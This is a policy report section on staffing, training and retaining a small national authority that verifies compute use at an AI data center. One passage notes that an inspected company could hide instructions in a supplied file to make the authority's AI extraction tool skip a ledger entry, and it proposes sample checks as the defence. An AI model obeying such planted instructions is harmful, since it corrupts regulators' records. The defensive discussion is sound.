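An official works about 200 days a year after holidays, sickness and training. If every task took 50% longer, the total would be about 300 days, or one and a half full-time jobs.

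The first year would take longer, about 280 days in total. Building the ledger from old invoices might add 20 days, and estimating the site's size from scratch 10. Setting up the meter and making the first reference recordings might add 20, and agreeing procedures and confidentiality rules with the companies 30.

An investigation could take more staff time than planned in any year. One false entry in a server sample would lead to a full count, which would take one inspector 217 hours, or about 27 days. The meter's alarm setting could add even more work. The estimate assumes that the software checks a whole day of readings together, which causes very few false alarms. If it checked each five-minute window separately, following up the alarms would take almost 70 days a year.

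### How two to five people can cover the roles

| Staff | Division of the work | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Two | One person is lead and auditor, the other is the cloud engineer and reads the power data | Power engineer for drawings and visits, machine-learning engineer |
| Three | Lead, auditor and cloud engineer | Power engineer, machine-learning engineer |
| Four | The same three and a power engineer who also works for the energy ministry | Machine-learning engineer |
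| Five | One person for each role | Only specialists from the inspectorate |

Two people have enough hours for the work, but the person who reconciles the records also decides whether the operator's explanation is good enough. Auditors normally separate these duties because people tend to overlook their own mistakes, and because a company needs to win over only one official when the duties are combined. If the authority can afford only two people, the inspectorate should review a sample of the cases they close.

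With three people, the lead can review the auditor's work, and the office stays open while the other two count servers. The cloud engineer can learn to make the two basic estimates of a training run, so the machine-learning engineer can spend that time on disputed cases.

Five full-time people are too many for one site. A machine-learning engineer with 24 days of work a year would soon be bored or out of practice, so that post makes sense only if the person also teaches, does research or works for another regulator.

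### Own staff or outside help

The best reason to employ technical staff is to notice when outsiders are wrong. For example, a contractor might offer a fast meter that averages each reading over a full second, which would hide most training from the detection software. An authority without an engineer would probably not ask about the averaging time.

The operator's explanations are riskier to rely on, because the operator gains if the authority believes them. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* gives examples from other industries. Tobacco companies systematically deceived the public about the effects of smoking, and the drug maker Purdue Pharma admitted to criminal conduct that misled regulators and the public. An AI data center is harder for an outsider to understand than a cigarette, so the authority needs staff who can test the operator's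 claims. If the operator says that 100 servers are idle because of a network fault, for example, someone in the authority has to know which log would confirm it.

A small authority will find it difficult to hire its first specialist. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that hiring managers in the US government often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and evaluate specialists quickly. A small state could ask the inspectorate or another country's authority to join the interviews.

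Borrowed experts are the better choice for skills the authority needs only a few weeks a year. They also bring recent experience, which an official who left industry five years ago may lack. The main problem is conflicts of interest. The Institute for Law & AI notes that many AI experts hold stock options or similar stakes in companies, and that few will sell them for a short appointment. Restrictions on later work can also last for years after the appointment ends. In a small country, the people who know the site best probably work for its operator or hope to. The authority can reduce the risk by borrowing experts from abroad and having its own staff keep the files.

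Countries would need far fewer specialists if they pooled them in the inspectorate. If thirty countries each had one site like the invented one, they would together need 720 days of machine-learning work a year. Four people could do that, but thirty would be needed if each country hired its own. The pooled specialists would also see many sites, so they could recognize an unusual one.

There is currently no AI inspectorate, and one couldn't do the monthly work of updating the ledger and chasing missing invoices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That is a little over two per facility. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has only about 100 inspectors. At the IAEA's rate, an AI inspectorate could join a few server counts, but local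 officials would still have to do the monthly work.

Automated monitoring works continuously, even when no inspectors are on site. International bodies already depend on it. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, inspectors who worked for an institution used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to inspect each other. Remote monitoring could eventually replace many visits to AI data centers, but Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. An authority that bought monitoring equipment would also still need engineers to test the sensors and investigate the alarms.

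For one or two sites, the most sensible arrangement is three permanent officials who borrow a power engineer from within the country and a machine-learning engineer from abroad. The officials need only enough technical knowledge to ask for the evidence behind the experts' conclusions and to recognize when an answer avoids the question.

### How far AI tools can do the document work

Document work takes up about half of the estimated 198 days a year: 24 days on the ledger, 32 on users, 12 on filing and 30 on the sampled jobs. AI tools can extract serial numbers from scanned packing lists, translate contracts, and match company names that differ only in spelling. If these tools halved the time spent on documents, the total would fall to about 150 days, but the authority would still need all five roles.

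Officials can check an extraction tool's output with the same sampling method they use for servers. If the tool extracts 2,600 serial numbers, they would compare 76 random rows with the original documents. The extracted quantities should also add up to the total on each invoice.

The authority has to consider where the tool runs, because the files contain business secrets and the most convenient AI service might belong to Tenant A, itself an AI developer, or to one of its competitors. Running an openly available model on the authority's own computer avoids sharing the files with either. The companies under inspection also supply most of the documents, and one of them could hide instructions in a file to make the tool skip an entry. This is another reason to compare a sample with the originals.

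Data-center operators trust AI more with analysis than with control. In the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 71% said they would let an adequately trained system analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms, and 55% would let it write operating procedures. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of equipment. The survey measured operators' confidence in AI rather than its accuracy, but the authority could similarly use AI to sort alarms and draft letters and have an official decide whether to close a case.

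An official could also ask an AI tool whether Tenant A's explanation for low utilization is plausible. The answer may well be right, but if Tenant A's engineers dispute it, the authority needs someone who understands the reasoning and can defend it to a court or the inspectorate.

### Specialists who are scarce everywhere

Very few people work on methods for verifying AI agreements. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, California, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Cankaya calls the field "tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". One workshop's attendance doesn't show the size of the whole field, but this description suggests that it probably doesn't have hundreds of active specialists. The skills needed include data-center networking, analog electronics, cryptography and hardware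 security. Specialists in side channels, the physical signals such as power draw that reveal what a chip is doing, come from some of the same professions.

AI safety in general attracts many more people. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete fellowships in 2026, and many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But the programs focus heavily on research. An authority needs someone willing to read other people's training logs, and may find more candidates among the rejected applicants than among the graduates.

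The UK has what it describes as the largest government technical team in the world for AI safety and security. The team has just over 100 of the AI Security Institute's roughly 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. The institute's researchers mainly study what AI models can do and how to make them safe, so even there only some would have the skills to inspect a data center.

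The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has struggled to hire. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens.

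Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that by mid-2026 the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. It had grown, but apparently by less than planned. In July, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 more posts in 2027, if the budget allows. One profile, a specialist in accelerators, training infrastructure and the hardware supply chain, is close to what a verification authority needs. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six, so a small state will be competing with Brussels for these specialists until their contracts end, when it may be able to recruit them.

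In the United States, money and turnover are the more visible problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main office for testing advanced AI. NIST, its parent standards agency, now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's operational budget at $15 million and recommends $84 million a year and a staff of 184.

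Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. CyberScoop reports that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 employees in a year and now has 289. These losses suggest that a small authority shouldn't count on the US government to lend it many specialists. They don't prove that specialists are hard to find, because government cuts contributed to them.

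### The pay gap

Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who give these figures, point out that arms control has traditionally recruited from fields with few private employers. An AI inspector would have many more alternatives in industry than a chemical weapons inspector does. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts about 1.6 million US job postings for AI developers since 2010.

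Even generous public salaries are well below those of AI companies. Transformer found that the EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. The UK pays more by adding a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, another job advertisement, the highest band is £145,000, made up of a £74,605 salary and a £70,395 allowance.

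A small authority needs someone who can tell whether a training log makes sense, and a good engineer from a university or a smaller company could do that. The comparison with AI companies exaggerates the problem in this respect, because the people who earn $3 million there build the most advanced models.

The authority can afford even expensive specialists if they work part-time. An engineer paid $500,000 for a year of 200 working days would cost $60,000 for 24 days, less than the price of one of the operator's 2,600 servers. It is harder to persuade an AI company to release an engineer for those days, and to make sure that the company isn't Tenant A or a competitor.

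### Skills that most states already have

Every country with customs duties and taxes employs people who compare invoices with goods and trace the owners of companies. These officials would do about a third of the work at the hypothetical site. They may be busy, and their ministry may not want to release them, but the government can resolve either problem without recruiting anyone.

Every country with a grid also has power engineers, though data centers increasingly compete for them. In the Uptime Institute's survey, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills has risen 13 percentage points since 2023, to 38%, and 34% reported a gap in mechanical skills. An authority that needs an engineer for 16 days a year should therefore borrow one from the energy ministry rather than compete for a full-time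 recruit. According to the survey, part of the shortage comes from experienced staff retiring, and some of them might accept a few weeks of inspection work.

Governments usually have a regulator that could take on the task. When the EU's AI Act required each member state to name authorities to supervise AI systems, several small states chose an existing one. Cyprus appointed its Commissioner of Communications, and Lithuania gave the main role to its communications regulator. Communications regulators already license companies, protect commercial secrets and employ network engineers. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found that 67% of the 30 countries in its database divide the work among existing authorities.

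Choosing an authority can take a long time. EU governments had until August 2, 2025, to name theirs. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 had clearly done so by June 17, 2026, while twelve had made partial progress and six had named none. Several governments were waiting for legislation, so the delay isn't evidence of a shortage of experts, but a state could lose a year before it advertises the first job. Even after it is named, an authority may lack staff, although the AI Act requires governments to give these bodies adequate technical and human resources.

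A small state will probably find the cloud systems engineer the hardest of the three permanent posts to fill. Banks, telecom companies and universities employ such people, but few will have managed thousands of accelerators, and the local employer with the most relevant experience is likely to be the operator. The authority could hire someone who has run a smaller cluster and who could learn the rest from the inspectorate's specialists. It should fill this post first, because other parts of government can lend it an auditor and a power engineer.

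## Training and keeping verification staff

The authority in the invented country can borrow an auditor from customs and hire a cloud engineer from a bank, but neither will have inspected an AI data center. Three to six weeks of training should be enough for them to start supervised work, because their professions are closely related to it. Keeping them will probably be harder. After two years, the cloud engineer will know more about the country's largest AI site than almost anyone outside it, and the site's operator will be an obvious next employer.

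### How existing inspectorates train people

The IAEA recruits experienced engineers and scientists as nuclear inspectors, along with a few people from accounting and business. An introductory course first brings them to a common level. IAEA Bulletin (2001) describes recruits spending ten weeks learning about nuclear accounting, surveillance and measuring equipment. They then practised auditing records and verifying fuel at a reactor before going on real inspections with experienced colleagues. They took further courses within a year or two.

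By 2010 the IAEA's introductory course for inspectors lasted three months. According to IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010), 13 recruits took written and oral tests and finished with an inspection exercise at an operating nuclear power plant. The class was small compared with the usual intake of 20 to 30 a year reported in IAEA's *Training the Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006).

The IAEA has also run a traineeship since 1983 for young professionals, mainly from states with little or no nuclear industry, according to its *Safeguards training*. The next one starts in February 2027, lasts about eight months and has up to nine places. Applicants need a degree in science or engineering, and trainees are not promised a job afterward. IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) lists a stipend of about €3,000 for the first month and €2,050 for each later month, or roughly €17,350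 per trainee before flights and insurance.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, runs an Associate Programme for mid-career chemists and chemical engineers with at least five years' experience, especially those from developing countries. The 2026 programme had 32 places and lasted about nine weeks, which participants split between OPCW offices, a university and a chemical plant. OPCW's *Invitation to Apply to the Associate Programme 2026* (2025) also lists a two-day tabletop inspection exercise and visits to Dutch customs and the port of Rotterdam.

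OPCW (2022) reported that the first 22 programmes had trained over 540 people from 121 countries, and that more than 20 of them, about 4%, later joined the OPCW's staff. This share is a poor measure of whether the training works, because the programme's first aim is to help countries apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at home.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has been developing training for inspectors since 1997, although its treaty is still not in force. According to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*, about 170 people are on the organization's roster of "surrogate inspectors" after three training cycles. They stay on it only while their governments keep nominating them and they refresh their skills and remain physically fit. InDepthNews' *How to Search a 1000 km2 Area to Look for Evidence* (2019) describes one cycle as three years of training for 70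 scientists from 44 countries.

The individual courses are short. A five-day course in April 2025 on supporting inspectors in the field had 28 trainees from 18 countries, according to CTBTO's *Building Self-Sufficiency in On-site Inspection Operations*. A four-day course for team leaders on writing reports had 13, the CTBTO says.

Full rehearsals are rare and expensive. The CTBTO held its first in Kazakhstan in 2008, its second in Jordan in 2014, and its third in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the Namibian exercise involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organizers had prepared. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, or roughly US$9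 million at 17 to the dollar.

### What carries over to computing

The IAEA trains inspectors first in a classroom, then through practice at a real facility, and then on inspections alongside someone experienced. This order would suit an AI authority well, as would the IAEA's method of designing courses, which it took from the training of nuclear plant operators. The training staff first list what an inspector must be able to do, then build lessons for those tasks and check afterwards whether people can do them. Staff can then skip training their tasks don't require, such as a week on transformers for a customs auditor.

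Small countries could also share courses. The Greek Atomic Energy Commission has hosted a six-month radiation protection course with the IAEA eight times, and 140 people from Europe and Central Asia have graduated, according to the IAEA. The OPCW and Malaysia held a shorter course, lasting three days, in Kuala Lumpur in 2026. Regulators and company representatives worked through realistic inspection scenarios together, according to Indian Chemical News (2026). Operators who have practiced an inspection are less likely to obstruct a real one by accident.

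The CTBTO's experience shows that governments will train inspectors before a treaty takes effect, but a long wait would do more damage in computing because the technology changes quickly. Google had not yet installed its first AI accelerator when the CTBTO held its exercise in Jordan in 2014. Chemical weapons have changed so little that inspection procedures from 1997 largely still work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with AI capabilities, which change every 6 to 24 months, and conclude that inspectors' procedures would need continuous revision.

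The authority's training should therefore separate lasting skills from details that go out of date. Keeping a ledger, drawing a random sample, tracing a company's owners and questioning an engineer will be much the same in ten years. Product names, server power ratings, peak speeds, management software and export rules may all be out of date within two years. A small authority has an advantage because its staff need to know only the hardware in their own country. While the invented site runs on H100s, an estimated three days of refresher training a year should be enough, with an extra session before any new type of accelerator arrives.

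Power plants and chemical plants have hosted inspectors for decades, but an AI operator may refuse to let trainees practice near a paying customer's machines. Trainees can learn to count servers and read logs reasonably well at a university computing center with a few dozen accelerators. They will have to learn what a run on thousands of accelerators looks like from recordings and old logs.

### A training sequence

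All the durations below are estimates for the invented site.

| Role | What the person learns first | Test | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling engineer | How much power AI servers draw, the formulas for IT power, why a meter's averaging time matters | A month of meter data and an unfamiliar cooling schedule | 3 |
| Customs and records auditor | AI product names and how to convert them into accelerators, export-control numbers, forms of tenancy | A ledger with planted errors | 5 |
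| Cloud systems engineer | How large accelerator clusters work, how to read serial numbers with the manufacturer's software, the two estimates of a training run | A training declaration, and one altered job log among genuine ones | 6 |
| Machine-learning engineer | Rules of evidence, confidentiality, compute accounting | A written opinion on a disputed declaration | 1 |
| Lead | Legal powers, uncertainty, interviewing, when to refer a case | A mock interview and decisions on four case files | 4 |

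Everyone spends the first week together learning the units, the authority's four questions, how to handle confidential files and how to stay safe in a server hall. In the last week, everyone does a joint exercise except the machine-learning engineer, whom the authority borrows for only 24 days a year.

The training totals 19 weeks, or 95 working days, which is about half the time a year of routine checks takes. Each new staff member should then work under supervision for two quarters, long enough to do every quarterly task twice. Until an international inspectorate exists, authorities in neighbouring countries could supervise each other's new staff.

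### Four exercises

**Meter data (one day).** The trainee gets 2,880 readings, taken every 15 minutes over a 30-day month, with the outdoor temperatures and the generator log. The trainer has planted one reading in the wrong unit and a two-hour gap during which the site ran on its generators. From the middle of the month, every reading is also about 400 kilowatt-hours higher. That is 1.6 MW, as much as the 100 extra servers at the invented site would need. But the weather turns hot on the same day, so the chillers could also be the cause. To do well, the trainee should give both explanations and ask the operator for separate readings of IT power, which would rise only if servers caused the change.

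In a two-day exercise, the trainee compares 2,600 ledger rows with a folder of invoices, packing lists and customs entries. The trainer has planted 20 errors in the ledger, including a rack that a clerk counted as superchips, a faulty server that left without an export entry, and two mistakes that cancel each other out in the total. The trainer also counts how many correct rows the trainee marks as wrong, because every false query wastes the operator's time and reduces the authority's credibility.

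**An interview with a mock cloud operator (half a day).** A trainer plays the manager of the reseller, who never lies but answers only the exact question. If the trainee asks whether any customer rents more than 500 accelerators, the manager says no and doesn't mention that five customers share a parent company. The manager also claims that a confidentiality agreement forbids naming customers, and the trainee has to know which law overrides it. Afterwards, the trainee writes a note that separates what the manager said, what the documents showed and what the trainee inferred. The IAEA teaches similar skills in a course where inspectors practise noticing, remembering and interpreting what they see at a facility.

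In a half-day exercise, the trainee checks a training declaration. A developer declares that it trained a sparse model with 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active for each token, on 12 trillion tokens. It says the run took 20 days on 4,000 H100s, using 16-bit numbers. The trainee should calculate 6 × 30 billion × 12 trillion = 2.16 × 10^24 FLOP. The accelerators could have done at most 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so utilization was about 32%, which is plausible. A trainee who uses the total number of parameters gets 316% and should notice that this is impossible. The trainer then produces the operator's records, which show that the developer reserved the machines for 30 days. The trainee has to ask what the machines were used for during the other ten days.

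An afternoon with the labelled satellite images in the Federation of American Scientists' guide is enough for staff to learn when to ask the inspectorate for help with an image.

### Testing competence

The authority should test trainees on a new set of files, because a certificate of attendance doesn't show that they can do the job. Someone who did not teach the course should mark the test.

At least one of the lead's four case files should contain no violation. Trainees expect an exam to contain a hidden problem, and an inspector who always finds one is nearly as harmful as an inspector who never does. To pass, the lead must close the case that has no violation, refer the serious one, and cite a record that supports each conclusion.

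The ledger test needs a pass mark, but a small test gives only a rough measure of skill. If an auditor finds all 20 planted errors, the authority can be 95% confident that the auditor would catch at least 86% of similar errors. If the auditor finds 18, the 86% falls to about 72%. A sensible rule would be to pass anyone who finds at least 18 and retest them with new errors after six months, which would also show whether they have kept the skill.

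### Measures to keep people

**Pay exceptions.** Higher pay can reduce departures, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, according to the US Government Accountability Office. In 2002 Congress let the commission pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, as banking regulators already did. Turnover then fell, but the end of the dot-com boom had also made private jobs scarcer.

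Tanzania had less success when it moved tax collection to a new authority with much higher salaries in 1996. In a 2003 study, Odd-Helge Fjeldstad concluded that corruption had fallen at first and then returned, because businesses could offer more in bribes than the state could afford to pay in salaries. Some former tax officers had also gone to work for private firms, which valued their contacts inside the authority. A pay exception for the cloud engineer may stop that person from leaving for a bank, but it won't protect the authority from an operator with a strong reason to buy influence.

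A service bond requires people to stay for a number of years after training or repay the cost. Singapore uses bonds for its government scholarships, and some scholars pay to leave early. The OPCW can demand a refund from participants who drop out of its programme, but this doesn't oblige graduates to stay in any job afterwards.

A bond helps retain staff only if repaying it would be a burden. The stipend for an IAEA traineeship is about what a machine-learning engineer on $500,000 a year earns in two weeks, so an AI company could easily repay it. The same sum would matter far more to an auditor whose alternative is another government office. Staff also tend to leave on the day their bonds expire, so an authority with four people should have the bonds end in different years.

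A secondment of a few months to a foreign data center or an AI safety institute would give the cloud engineer recent experience and a reason to stay, but the host may offer the engineer a job. International bodies also recruit people they host, and the IAEA says its traineeship is meant to produce candidates for its own posts as well as national ones. The OPCW's 4% suggests that few people leave this way, but a team of four can't spare anyone. To reduce the risk, the authority can send people for three months instead of a year and keep their post and promotion prospects open. It should not send anyone to the operator it inspects.

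The IAEA's rules in 2001 required at least six years of relevant experience for one grade of inspector and ten for the next, so junior inspectors could see how to advance. In an office of four, however, the only promotion is to the lead's job. The simplest remedy is to place the posts in a larger regulator, where an auditor can advance without leaving the government.

The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain. They recommend that an AI inspectorate learn from this. A national authority could recruit inspectors who reach the limit, especially for the lead's post.

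Part-time academic posts suit the machine-learning engineer best. A lecturer who works 24 days a year for the authority can continue teaching and doing research, and the university pays most of the salary. The CTBTO's roster works similarly, with government nominees returning for courses and exercises. If a dispute arises during exams, the lecturer may not respond for three weeks, so the contract should reserve some days for urgent cases. The university must also disclose any funding it receives from the operator or its tenants.

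Written procedures make staff departures less disruptive, though they don't prevent them. The IAEA's handbook for inspectors of nuclear power plants, for example, gives guidance on planning and conducting inspections and evaluating the findings. The CTBTO has gone further and recorded course presentations as refresher material for the people on its roster.

The invented authority needs a much shorter manual, perhaps 30 pages. The most valuable parts are the things staff usually know but don't write down: why the conversion sheet counts a product the way it does, which harmless events set off the power meter, and why the lead closed each old case. Someone other than the writer should test each procedure. If the power engineer can follow the cloud engineer's instructions and produce the same count, the instructions are good enough.

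The best combination for this site is a pay supplement for the cloud engineer, permanent contracts within a larger regulator, and a tested manual. A training bond makes sense only for long courses abroad.

### When the only experts work for the operator

If the operator employs nearly everyone in the country who has managed a large cluster, the authority will either hire some of the operator's engineers or depend on them for explanations.

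The US office that inspected offshore oil platforms from Lake Charles, Louisiana, had this problem. In 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors there had accepted gifts from oil companies, including tickets to a football game. One had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Many inspectors had previously worked in the industry and had grown up in the same towns as the people they were inspecting. No rule can change who went to school together, so the authority has to limit what any one relationship can affect:

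- Staff declare shares, outside income, job offers and close relatives at the operator or a tenant every year, and immediately if anything changes.
- Anyone who starts talking to an inspected company about a job stops working on its files the same day.
- A recruit from the operator may explain how its systems work, but for two years may not close a case about it.
- Two people attend every visit and every important meeting, and both sign the notes.

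Other regulators also limit where staff can work after they leave and how long they can stay at one site. In the United States, senior bank examiners may not work for a bank they examined until a year after they leave government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but moves them after at most seven years. A country with a single AI site cannot rotate inspectors between sites, but it could exchange inspectors with a neighbour for one or two server counts a year. It could also pay part of a departing official's salary during the waiting period, because a one-year ban might otherwise discourage good candidates in a country where only one company needs their skills.

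The operator's engineers can still tell the authority where a log is and how the software produced it. An independent specialist from abroad can then judge whether the log supports the operator's claim.

Security vetting checks whether someone is hiding debts, criminal connections or a relationship with a foreign government. It can take months, so it should begin as soon as a candidate accepts the job and continue while they train on invented files. The authority can ask the home governments of borrowed specialists to confirm their clearances.

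Vetting covers an official's past, but an honest official can come under pressure later, so the authority should also limit each person's access to the files their job requires. The auditor needs customers' names but not Tenant A's training code, while the machine-learning engineer needs the code but not the reseller's customer list. If the file system records who opens each document, the lead can check that these limits are working. Someone outside the team, perhaps in the national audit office, should check the lead's access.

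### When one of four people leaves

Small teams lose people often enough to plan for it. Assuming each of four people has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 48% in one year and 86% over three years.

The hypothetical site needs only about 198 days of work a year, so the other three staff have enough hours to cover the work, but they may not have the skills or legal authority to do it.

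| Who leaves | What suffers | Who can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Legal orders, referrals, final decisions | A deputy from the parent regulator |
| Auditor | Import ledger, customer lists, server counts | A customs officer who has taken the course |
| Cloud engineer | Job logs, training declarations, server counts | The power engineer for counts, a borrowed specialist for logs |
| Power engineer | Drawings, meter tests | The cloud engineer for the meter, a ministry colleague for drawings |

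The auditor shouldn't replace the lead, because the two duties need to stay separate.

Losing the cloud engineer would do the most damage. Suppose it takes seven and a half months to recruit a replacement and six weeks to train them. Over those nine months, the authority would miss 36 days of the cloud engineer's work and three quarterly reviews of training declarations. The new engineer would then need two quarters under supervision before working alone.

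If nobody covered the server counts, the authority would also miss three of the year's four visits, and its chance of finding at least one of ten false entries on the operator's list would drop from about 70% to 26%. In the same nine months, the 800 undeclared accelerators could do nearly enough computing to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The authority can prepare cheaply for staff departures. If each of the four staff members spends two days a quarter doing a colleague's work, the total is 32 days a year, about a sixth of the routine workload. The law should name the lead's deputy so that the office can still demand documents if the lead resigns. Two people should always hold the passwords and the keys to the file room. The authority can also ask departing staff to stay on a roster for a year and answer questions for a daily fee, unless they have joined the operator or a tenant.

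Many banks require employees in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks off each year, during which a colleague does their work and may discover irregularities. The authority could use the same rule to test whether its staff can cover for one another. If it scheduled the cloud engineer's leave during a server count, it would learn whether the others could manage alone, and the engineer would return afterwards to answer any questions they couldn't.
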